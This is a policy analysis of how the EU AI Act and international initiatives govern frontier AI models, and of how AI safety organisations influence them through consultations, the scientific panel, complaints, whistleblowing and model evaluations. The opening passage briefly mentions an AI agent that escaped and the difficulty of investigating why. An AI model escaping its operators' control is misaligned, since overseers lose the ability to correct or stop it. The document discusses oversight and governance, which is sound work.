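A national authority could therefore investigate the damage in its own country fairly well, but would have trouble finding out why the agent escaped. The AI Office can question the lab, but may not hear from every victim. Both would learn much more if national authorities passed incident reports to the AI Office and it shared what the labs told it. The Act contains no detailed procedure for sharing information about incidents with models, and confidentiality rules may make this harder.

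### Two proposals for an international body

Finland and Norway published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* on 21 September 2026. In it, they ask companies to accept mandatory testing before deployment, with independent evaluators who get enough access to assess the risks. They also ask UN members to consider creating an international institution that could set standards, help verify that countries and companies keep to them, and bring governments together when models reach certain capability levels.

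*A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) lists leaders from 20 countries as signatories, eight of them EU members: Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Ireland, Latvia, the Netherlands and Spain. (*Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) counted 21 countries a day later, perhaps because the list was still open.) France, Italy and Poland were not on the Finnish list. Neither were the United States and China, where most of the leading labs are based, so an institution that can't verify anything in those two countries would miss most of the danger.

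Commission President Ursula von der Leyen also signed, so the Commission has joined a call for governments and regional organisations to coordinate their standards, report serious incidents to each other and give all countries access to trusted evaluations. National safety bodies would have to do much of that work, but most member states don't have one.

Canada has proposed a Technology Stability Board. Its AI minister, Evan Solomon, was already discussing an AI safety organisation with G7 partners in September (The Canadian Press, *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*, 2026). On 3 December he told reporters that the world needs such a body very soon because AI safety and cybersecurity are urgent (Karadeglija, *AI minister says need for global tech stability board is urgent*, 2026).

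The name recalls the Financial Stability Board, which the Canadian prime minister, Mark Carney, chaired from 2011 to 2018. That board coordinates financial regulators and recommends common standards, but it can't inspect a bank or force a country to comply. It has some success because its members can write the standards into their own rules and enforce them. National regulators in the EU can't enforce rules on models, so an AI version would work less well for EU governments acting alone, and the Commission would need a seat.

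Canada's plan could start sooner, because a few willing governments can set up a board without waiting for the UN. The Finnish and Norwegian plan would give a say to countries such as Kenya, which are affected by advanced models but have little influence over the labs. The two plans are compatible, and Carney also signed the Finnish and Norwegian call.

Diplomacy has already produced some promises from AI developers. On 9 November, nine governments and nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral, signed the Paris Declaration. Finland, France and the Netherlands were the only EU members to sign. According to Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), developers promised to build ways to shut down their models, including during training and internal use. Signatories also agreed to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard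 format and to improve information sharing about serious cyber and AI control incidents.

The promise about internal use is valuable because it covers the period that the Act's research exclusion may leave out. But the declaration has no penalties or deadlines, and Google and Meta have not signed it. The declaration also refers to safety standards under the oversight of "competent national authorities", which in the EU have no power to enforce the AI Act's rules on models. France could use INESIA to check whether a lab keeps its promises, if the lab gives it access. Finland and the Netherlands would first have to decide who should check.

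A binding treaty would be harder for individual member states to negotiate. The EU treaties generally give the EU the exclusive right to conclude international agreements that could affect common EU rules. Finland could propose and argue for a treaty on how labs must test advanced models, but it probably couldn't join one without the EU, because such a treaty would very likely affect the AI Act.

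## Where can AI safety organisations take part, and what have they achieved?

AI safety organisations have had their clearest influence in Brussels, where they helped write the code of practice for advanced models and now help the AI Office test those models. They have had hardly any visible effect on national implementing laws. "AI safety organisation" here means a non-profit or research group mainly concerned with severe harm from AI, such as loss of control. Digital rights groups, which mostly work on problems such as discrimination and surveillance, can take part in the same ways.

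| Route | Who can use it | What it can change |
|---|---|---|
| Consultations and hearings | Usually anyone can comment; parliaments invite speakers | The text of a law or guideline before adoption |
| National advisory councils | People the government appoints | Government policy, through advice |
| Standards committees | Experts admitted by a national standards body | What providers of high-risk systems do to comply |
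| EU advisory forum | Appointed members | The advice that the Commission and the AI Board receive |
| EU scientific panel | Appointed independent experts | Whether the AI Office looks into a model |
| Complaints | Anyone, if the complaint is about an AI system | Which systems an authority checks |
| Whistleblower tool | People who work with an AI provider | What the AI Office knows about a company |
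| Certification and outside evaluation | Approved or contracted organisations | Which products get a certificate; how the AI Office tests models |
| Training | Any organisation | Who is available to work for the authorities |

### Consultations and hearings

Industry associations, chambers of commerce and data protection officials all commented in detail on Germany's implementing law. No comparable comment from a group focused on advanced AI seems to be public for the German, Spanish or Dutch law, probably because these laws cover AI systems and leave general-purpose models to the Commission. But national laws do settle some questions that matter for severe risk. Ireland's law, for example, creates a national register of AI incidents, and a safety organisation could have asked for the register to include near misses.

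National parliaments can also put arguments to the European Commission. The French Senate sent it an opinion on a draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which model providers can voluntarily follow to show that they comply with the Act. The Commission replied that it had passed the opinion to the independent experts writing the code before they finished. The senators were particularly concerned about copyright, and the reply doesn't show whether the experts changed anything. Segerie (2026), who directs the French AI safety centre CeSIA, lists two Senate presentations in a CV, including one in front of the French AI minister.

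Written comments on a published draft are easier to evaluate than a presentation. In November 2026, Risto Uuk and Eliška Andrš of the Future of Life Institute commented on the draft procedure for AI Office investigations. They asked for protection for people who give the Commission information and for equal treatment on time limits. Anyone can check later whether the final regulation includes either change.

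### National advisory councils

A government chooses the members of its advisory council and doesn't have to follow their advice. The Future of Life Institute lists three such bodies in Austria: a board of experts from research and business, a forum of ministries, and a forum for other interested groups to give their views. Slovakia has had a commission on the ethics and regulation of AI since 2020. Sweden's AI Council exists to make Swedish AI more competitive, so a member who wanted stricter testing would have to explain how it helps Swedish companies.

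In 2024, Denmark set up a working group with members from civil society, industry, universities and public bodies, which was due to meet three or four times a year. Denmark still had nobody to handle complaints about deepfakes when the rules took effect in August 2026. A group like this can warn about such a gap, but it has no power to pass the law needed to close it.

### Standards committees

A joint committee of CEN and CENELEC, two European standardisation organisations, writes most of the harmonised standards for high-risk systems. Its members are national standards bodies, such as DIN in Germany and AFNOR in France. Each body runs a national committee that comments on drafts, sends experts to the European working groups and decides how the country votes. A safety organisation therefore normally joins through its national body, sometimes for a fee. SaferAI, a French non-profit that works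 on AI risk management, has taken part this way.

Standards work is slow and technical, but it can have a large effect. If the risk management standard requires a particular test, most providers will probably run it so that they are presumed to comply with the law.

Companies can afford to send more people. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, found in early 2025 that more than half of the joint committee's members worked for companies or consultancies, and only about a tenth came from civil society. The standards are also for high-risk systems, so they affect a hospital's diagnostic software much more than an AI lab's newest model.

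### The advisory forum

The AI Advisory Forum advises the European Commission and the AI Board on how to apply the Act. It has 174 appointed members, chosen from more than 700 applicants in civil society, universities and industry, according to the Commission's *AI Advisory Forum*. It also has five permanent members, according to the EU's fundamental rights agency (FRA, 2026), which is one of them. Three of the others are standardisation organisations. The forum must meet at least twice a year and publish an annual report (Future of Life Institute, *The Advisory Forum*, 2026).

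*Four things to know about the EU AI Act Advisory Forum*, by the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL), describes the forum as the only formal body with a mandated role for civil society. ECNL also criticises the Commission for taking nine months after applications closed to choose the forum's members. One member is Catelijne Muller, president of the Dutch group ALLAI, which announced her appointment in June (ALLAI, 2026).

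At the forum's second meeting, on 16 November 2026, members elected two co-chairs. Uuk reports that Laura Lázaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy and Technology Europe, a digital rights group, represents non-commercial views, and Catarina Santos Nunes of the Portuguese company Starkdata represents commercial ones. Members also discussed whether to advise on AI companions or AI agents. A single organisation has little weight among 174 members, and the Commission can ignore the forum's advice.

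### How the scientific panel can raise the alarm

The scientific panel is smaller and has a stronger formal power. Its 60 experts must be independent of AI providers, so lab employees cannot serve on it. They must also declare any interest that could reasonably appear to compromise their independence, including relevant circumstances of close family members, and the Commission publishes the declarations (European Commission (2025)).

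Under Article 90 of the AI Act, the panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert". The procedure has four steps:

1. The panel has reason to suspect that a general-purpose model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, or that it meets the conditions for a model with systemic risk.
2. It sends the AI Office a reasoned alert with the provider's point of contact, the facts and the reasons for concern. It may include information that it gathered itself.
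3. The Commission informs the AI Board and decides whether to use its powers, for example to demand documents or evaluate the model.
4. The AI Office tells the Board about any measures it takes.

The panel can also ask the Commission to request information from a provider. The Commission can refuse this request and can decide not to act on an alert. But it must inform the Board of an alert before using its powers, so national governments will know that the experts were worried.

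People from AI safety research lead the panel. Its chair, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, studies extreme risks from technology at the University of Cambridge. The vice-chair, Nicolas Moës, has been executive director of The Future Society, an AI policy non-profit. An outside organisation can't issue an alert or require the panel to consider one, but it can send the experts evidence, and they will probably be receptive. These ties could also cause problems, because if the panel issued an alert that The Future Society had campaigned for, the lab concerned would point out the connection.

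The panel does not appear to have published an alert so far.

### What a complaint can do

Under Article 85, reproduced in Eduverse's *Remedies and penalties*, any person or organisation with grounds to suspect a breach of the Act may complain, even if they aren't a victim. For example, a Finnish safety organisation could complain about an image app that readily makes fake nude pictures of real people, which the Act has banned since 2 December 2026. The organisation should take legal advice before testing the app, because making such pictures can itself be illegal.

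1. **It works out who is responsible.** If the company behind the app also built the model, the complaint goes to the AI Office. If the company licensed the model, it normally goes to a Finnish authority. The European Commission's *AI Act complaints tool* accepts only complaints about systems that the AI Office alone supervises.
2. **It submits the complaint with its evidence.** The AI Office accepts complaints in any official EU language, but not anonymous ones, according to Latvijas Banka, the Latvian central bank. National authorities have their own forms and procedures.
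3. **The authority takes the complaint into account.** Article 85 requires this, but leaves each authority to decide how. It could open an investigation, wait for similar complaints or do nothing further.
4. **The organisation looks for other remedies if nothing happens.** Article 85 leaves other legal routes open. For example, a person in one of the pictures could go to the data protection authority or to court.

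Article 85 does not let a complainant demand an investigation, a decision by a certain date, the company's documents, a fine or compensation. National law may add some rights, such as notice of where the complaint has gone. The GDPR, by contrast, lets the person whose data is at issue go to court if the data protection authority doesn't handle a complaint or report on it within three months. It would make sense to use both laws for the fake pictures.

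Consumer organisations that a member state has approved can also sue over breaches of the Act that harm consumers. Article 110 allows this by adding the Act to the EU directive on collective actions. Few AI safety organisations are likely to have this approval, but they could supply a consumer group with technical evidence.

It is much harder for a safety organisation to complain about a model itself. The European Commission's *Complaints channel downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* is only for companies and others that build AI systems on somebody else's model, and they must explain why they qualify. Finding a dangerous capability does not by itself make a safety organisation eligible. It might qualify if it offered a product built on the model, even for free, but the AI Office could be sceptical of a product that existed only to support a complaint.

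### Reports from inside a company

The Commission has a separate online tool for people who work with an AI provider. They can exchange messages with the AI Office while staying anonymous. The Office confirms receipt within seven working days and tells the person within fourteen whether it is responsible for the case, according to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. Within three months, or six in exceptional cases, it reports what it has done. An anonymous insider therefore gets clearer deadlines than an organisation that complains openly under Article 85.

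EU law has protected people who report breaches of the AI Act against retaliation since 2 August 2026. Before that, it protected them only if their report also concerned a field such as product safety or data protection (Law Society of Ireland, *EU sets up whistleblower tool for AI Act*). The protection depends on national laws in the EU, so an engineer in San Francisco probably couldn't rely on it against an American employer.

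Safety organisations can help insiders find a lawyer and decide what to report. Their own staff could probably use the AI Office's reporting tool if they had tested a model for a lab and discovered that the lab was concealing the results. There seem to be no public figures on how many reports the Office has received.

### Certification and outside evaluation

A safety organisation could in principle become a notified body and certify high-risk systems. It would need accreditation or a similar assessment, liability insurance and staff for routine inspections. It would mostly certify biometric systems and regulated products such as medical devices. Firms that already test products, such as Germany's TÜV companies, are much better suited to this work.

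Outside evaluation fits safety organisations better. The AI Office issued a €9.08 million tender for technical help with the risks of general-purpose models, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*. Five of its six parts each cover one type of risk: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; harmful manipulation; and sociotechnical risks, which arise from how society uses AI.

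*FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (FAR.AI, 2026) describes the contract on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. FAR.AI, a non-profit research organisation, leads the work with SaferAI and SecureBio, which assesses biological threats. GovAI, a research group on AI governance, is a subcontractor. Over three years, they will model how people could misuse AI to make such weapons, suggest thresholds for unacceptable risk, develop tests and assess leading models. CeSIA is part of another group, which works on manipulation.

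This is probably the most influential role that safety organisations now have under the Act, because the AI Office will use the results to judge whether a lab has managed its risks. The funding is modest, at about €1.5 million for each part if divided evenly, or €500,000 a year over three years.

There are also few evaluators. FAR.AI and the company Equistamp work on both the weapons and the manipulation contracts. CeSIA publicly urges the Commission to enforce the Act while working for it as a contractor, and stricter enforcement could bring its evaluators more work. This is a good reason to publish the methods so that others can repeat the tests, though it doesn't make CeSIA's tests wrong.

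### Training officials

Segerie founded ML4Good, a series of intensive AI safety courses that has run more than 20 times in Europe, Latin America and elsewhere, with some funding from the Commission. Segerie also teaches a university course on AI safety in Paris. Former participants now work at organisations including the AI Office and Mistral.

An authority with only a few dozen technical staff can gain a lot from one good recruit. But Segerie doesn't say how many people joined the AI Office, and some of them might have taken the job without the course. None of the listed employers is a national authority. Those authorities may need such recruits more, since Spain's AI agency took fifteen months to fill 15 posts.

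### Four organisations and their requests

**CeSIA** has a team of seven in France. In *The AI industry is where banking was in 2006* (2026), it set itself the goal of building, over 18 months, the institutional capacity to replace voluntary commitments with binding ones. That includes evaluation that doesn't depend on the goodwill of AI companies. In *Attachez vos ceintures* (July 2026), CeSIA objected that a pressure cooker needs outside certification before sale in Europe but an advanced AI model does not.

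The Act requires providers of the most capable models to evaluate them but doesn't require an outsider to do so. The code of practice does require independent external evaluation, with exceptions, for example if a provider can't find a qualified evaluator. Technology's Legal Edge notes that the drafters discussed dropping this requirement but kept it in the final version. Companies that haven't signed the code don't have to follow it.

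CeSIA also said that it was advising the French government on a national AI evaluation body (CeSIA), and France created such a body, INESIA, in early 2025. But France had already joined the international network of AI safety institutes, so it would probably have needed one anyway. Working with the government has not stopped CeSIA from criticising it. In November 2026, CeSIA said that President Macron's Paris Call for AI Safety, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral had signed, lacked enforcement power (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*).

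**The Future Society**, which works internationally, proposed several levels of duties for general-purpose models in 2023, with the strictest for the most capable. The final Act has two levels. But Spain, which then chaired the Council, was promoting a similar approach, so the resemblance is weak evidence that The Future Society influenced the Act.

According to a more recent memo listed in The Future Society's *Research and insights*, the wider community of experts should keep developing the "state of the art" standard that labs have a duty to meet in safety. Otherwise, a lab could treat whatever its competitors do as good enough. The AI Office's first decisions should show which interpretation it prefers.

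**Pour Demain** is a Swiss think tank that also works in Brussels. Switzerland has no vote on EU law, so the think tank has to persuade EU institutions or other governments. Its most visible recent work on the Act is an open letter with CeSIA and The Future Society.

**TÜV-Verband**, the association of German testing companies, welcomed the plan for Germany's implementing law to concentrate supervision at the Bundesnetzagentur and asked for capable authorities to be in place quickly. The final law makes that agency the default supervisor, with large exceptions. TÜV-Verband is not an AI safety organisation in the sense used here. TÜV companies sell testing services, so they have a commercial interest as well as a safety one.

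### The November 2026 open letter

The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain addressed their letter to the European Council, where the heads of state or government of the 27 countries meet. Two MEPs, Reinier van Lanschot and Lukas Sieper, and researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell joined them. According to Uuk, they asked the EU to:

1. enforce the Act and the code of practice fully, and follow the Commission's questions to labs with model evaluations, fines and removal from the market if necessary
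2. build the capacity to check what labs report, for example about computing power and test results, instead of relying on their own declarations
3. support the Technology Stability Board, the international body that Canada has proposed.

National leaders can't order the Commission to fine a lab, so they can only apply political pressure on the first request. The Commission was already questioning OpenAI and Anthropic before the letter appeared, so formal proceedings would not be good evidence that the letter worked.

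The second request suits its recipients better, because national governments are negotiating the EU's budget for 2028 to 2034, which could pay for more evaluators. If a government cited the letter when arguing for that money, that would be fairly good evidence that the letter had influence.

### How much lobbying do companies do?

The campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl calculated in 2025 that technology companies and their associations spend about €151 million a year lobbying the EU. They counted the equivalent of 890 full-time lobbyists, more than the number of MEPs. These figures cover all digital policy, so only part of the money goes on AI, but no AI safety organisation has resources close to these.

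Access matters as well as money. The 5Rights Foundation's *Open Joint Letter against the Delaying and Reopening of the AI Act* (2025) cites Corporate Europe Observatory's research on how large technology companies got privileged access to the drafting of the code of practice. Tech Policy Press' *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* accuses a few American companies of pressing the Commission to put their interests above the views of 1,000 other participants. According to the IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice*, several MEPs alleged when the code appeared that the Commission had allowed late changes that weakened public transparency and risk assessment.

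Companies also campaigned to delay the Act. In July 2025, nearly 50 chief executives asked for a two-year pause in some duties for general-purpose models and high-risk systems (Agence Europe's *Despite appeal from industry, European Commission not opening door*). The European DIGITAL SME Alliance's *Joint Letter* asked the Commission to delay the high-risk rules until at least August 2027, and no earlier than six months after the standards and guidance were ready. The 2026 amendment delayed the rules for Annex III systems until December 2027, but did not make that date depend on the standards, and it did not pause the duties of model providers.

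Companies have a legitimate reason to take part, since they know better than anyone which tests are practical. But officials who hear mainly from companies may overestimate the cost of a rule and underestimate the harm it prevents. The European AI & Society Fund's *Strategic actions for philanthropy and civil society* warns that companies will use the first years of the Act to loosen its rules and widen loopholes unless civil society takes an active part.

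### How good is the evidence of influence?

There is good evidence that an organisation influenced a text if it proposed a sentence that was missing from earlier drafts and an official credited the proposal when the sentence was added. Adopted wording without that credit is weaker evidence, but still much better than a meeting or a place on an agenda. For example, the AI Board heard a presentation in November 2026 of *A Transformative AI Strategy for Europe* (2026), written by independent experts without funding from companies or governments. This shows that national officials know the strategy exists, but not that any government will follow it.

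The table applies this test to some of the clearer cases, including the industry's request for a delay.

| Who asked | Request | Result | Evidence of influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| CeSIA | Its own wording in the code of practice | Segerie claims that the final draft contains it "verbatim" | Fairly good, if the passages match |
| Several safety groups | Independent evaluation of advanced models | In the voluntary code, with exceptions | Fairly good for the groups together, weak for any one of them |
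| Rights groups | Keep public registration of systems that providers exempt | Kept, but without the reasons or the countries of sale | Moderate |
| Rights groups | Set up the advisory forum | Members announced a month later | Weak |
| Companies | Delay the high-risk rules | Delayed by 12 to 16 months | Moderate |

Readers should be able to check Segerie's claim by comparing CeSIA's submissions with successive drafts of the code, but the CV doesn't identify the passages. Many of the people writing the code also probably agreed with CeSIA. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by FAR.AI, lists nine people who chaired work on safety and security, including Yoshua Bengio, a leading computer scientist who warns about extreme risks, and Markus Anderljung of GovAI. The head of the Institute for Law & AI also advised the AI Office on the code, according to LawAI's *2025 Annual Report* (2026).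 Safety researchers therefore influenced the code most by helping to write it, and some of the wording that outsiders proposed might have been included anyway.

In late 2025 the Commission proposed to drop public registration for high-risk systems that providers had exempted from the rules. CeSIA's *À qui profite la simplification des règles ?* criticised the wider proposal, arguing that it would make providers judges in their own case. The original Act already let providers exempt their own systems, so the change was that the public would no longer find out. Parliament and the Council restored registration. *Safeguard the AI Act* (2026), by the European digital rights network EDRi, welcomed this and asked, without success, for the missing details to be restored too. Civil society can claim only part of the credit, because data protection authorities had also opposed the Commission's proposal.

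On 29 April 2026, 35 organisations and researchers demanded a clear timetable for the advisory forum in a letter (EDRi, *The EU AI Office must prioritise setting up the Advisory Forum*, 2026). The Commission announced the members in early June. It had more than 700 applications to assess, so the selection must have been well advanced by April. The letter may have sped up the announcement a little.

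The same caution applies to crediting the companies with the delay, because the standards and many national authorities really were late, and some governments wanted the delay for their own reasons.

Pressure on national governments has achieved less. In September 2025, 31 organisations demanded faster national implementation (EDRi, *The European Commission and Member States must keep AI Act national implementation*, 2025). Nine months later, only nine countries had named both kinds of authority.

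### Does extreme risk crowd out present harms?

Some rights groups think attention to extreme risks has weakened protection against harms that are already happening. The code of practice is the best evidence for this. Early drafts treated threats to fundamental rights as one of the systemic risks that providers had to assess. Gilbert + Tobin's *EU's general purpose AI code* explains that the third draft moved them to a list of additional risks. The final version names four main risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation.

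CAIDP, a digital policy group that took part in drafting the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, objected that the third draft moved further from the Act's protection of fundamental rights. Benifei, Artigas and other negotiators of the Act (2025) insisted that providers must assess risks to these rights. Agence Europe's *Latest version of General Purpose AI Code of Practice* quotes MEPs' complaint that this assessment had become "suddenly entirely voluntary".

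The code's drafters replied that a developer can't foresee every use of a general-purpose model, so companies that build products on it should deal with risks to rights. This is reasonable for a hiring tool, where the harm depends largely on how an employer uses it. But the rules for such tools now don't apply until December 2027, which leaves a gap that the drafters probably didn't expect. Their argument is also weaker for a bias built into the model itself, because thousands of products could inherit it.

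Safety organisations can argue that AI safety and fundamental rights usually need the same things, such as outside testing, incident reports and an AI Office willing to use its powers. The MEP Brando Benifei signed both the 2025 letter on fundamental rights and CeSIA's July 2026 letter asking the Commission to enforce the rules for advanced models. The AI Office's tender also pays for work on sociotechnical risks. Rights groups condemned the 2026 amendment in Amnesty International's *EU* (2026), blaming deregulation and industry lobbying.

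Still, CEPS's *Europe needs a more strategic approach for tackling AI risks* (2026) describes the debate over AI risk as increasingly divisive, and where staff are scarce, different risks do compete for their time. An evaluator at the AI Office who spends a month on biological weapons can't spend it on discrimination. National authorities have hardly faced this competition so far, because they deal mostly with present harms and safety organisations rarely take part.

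The ban on fake intimate images would be a good issue for rights groups and safety organisations to work on together. Rights groups know the victims and have experience with complaints, while safety organisations know how to test whether an image generator's safeguards work.
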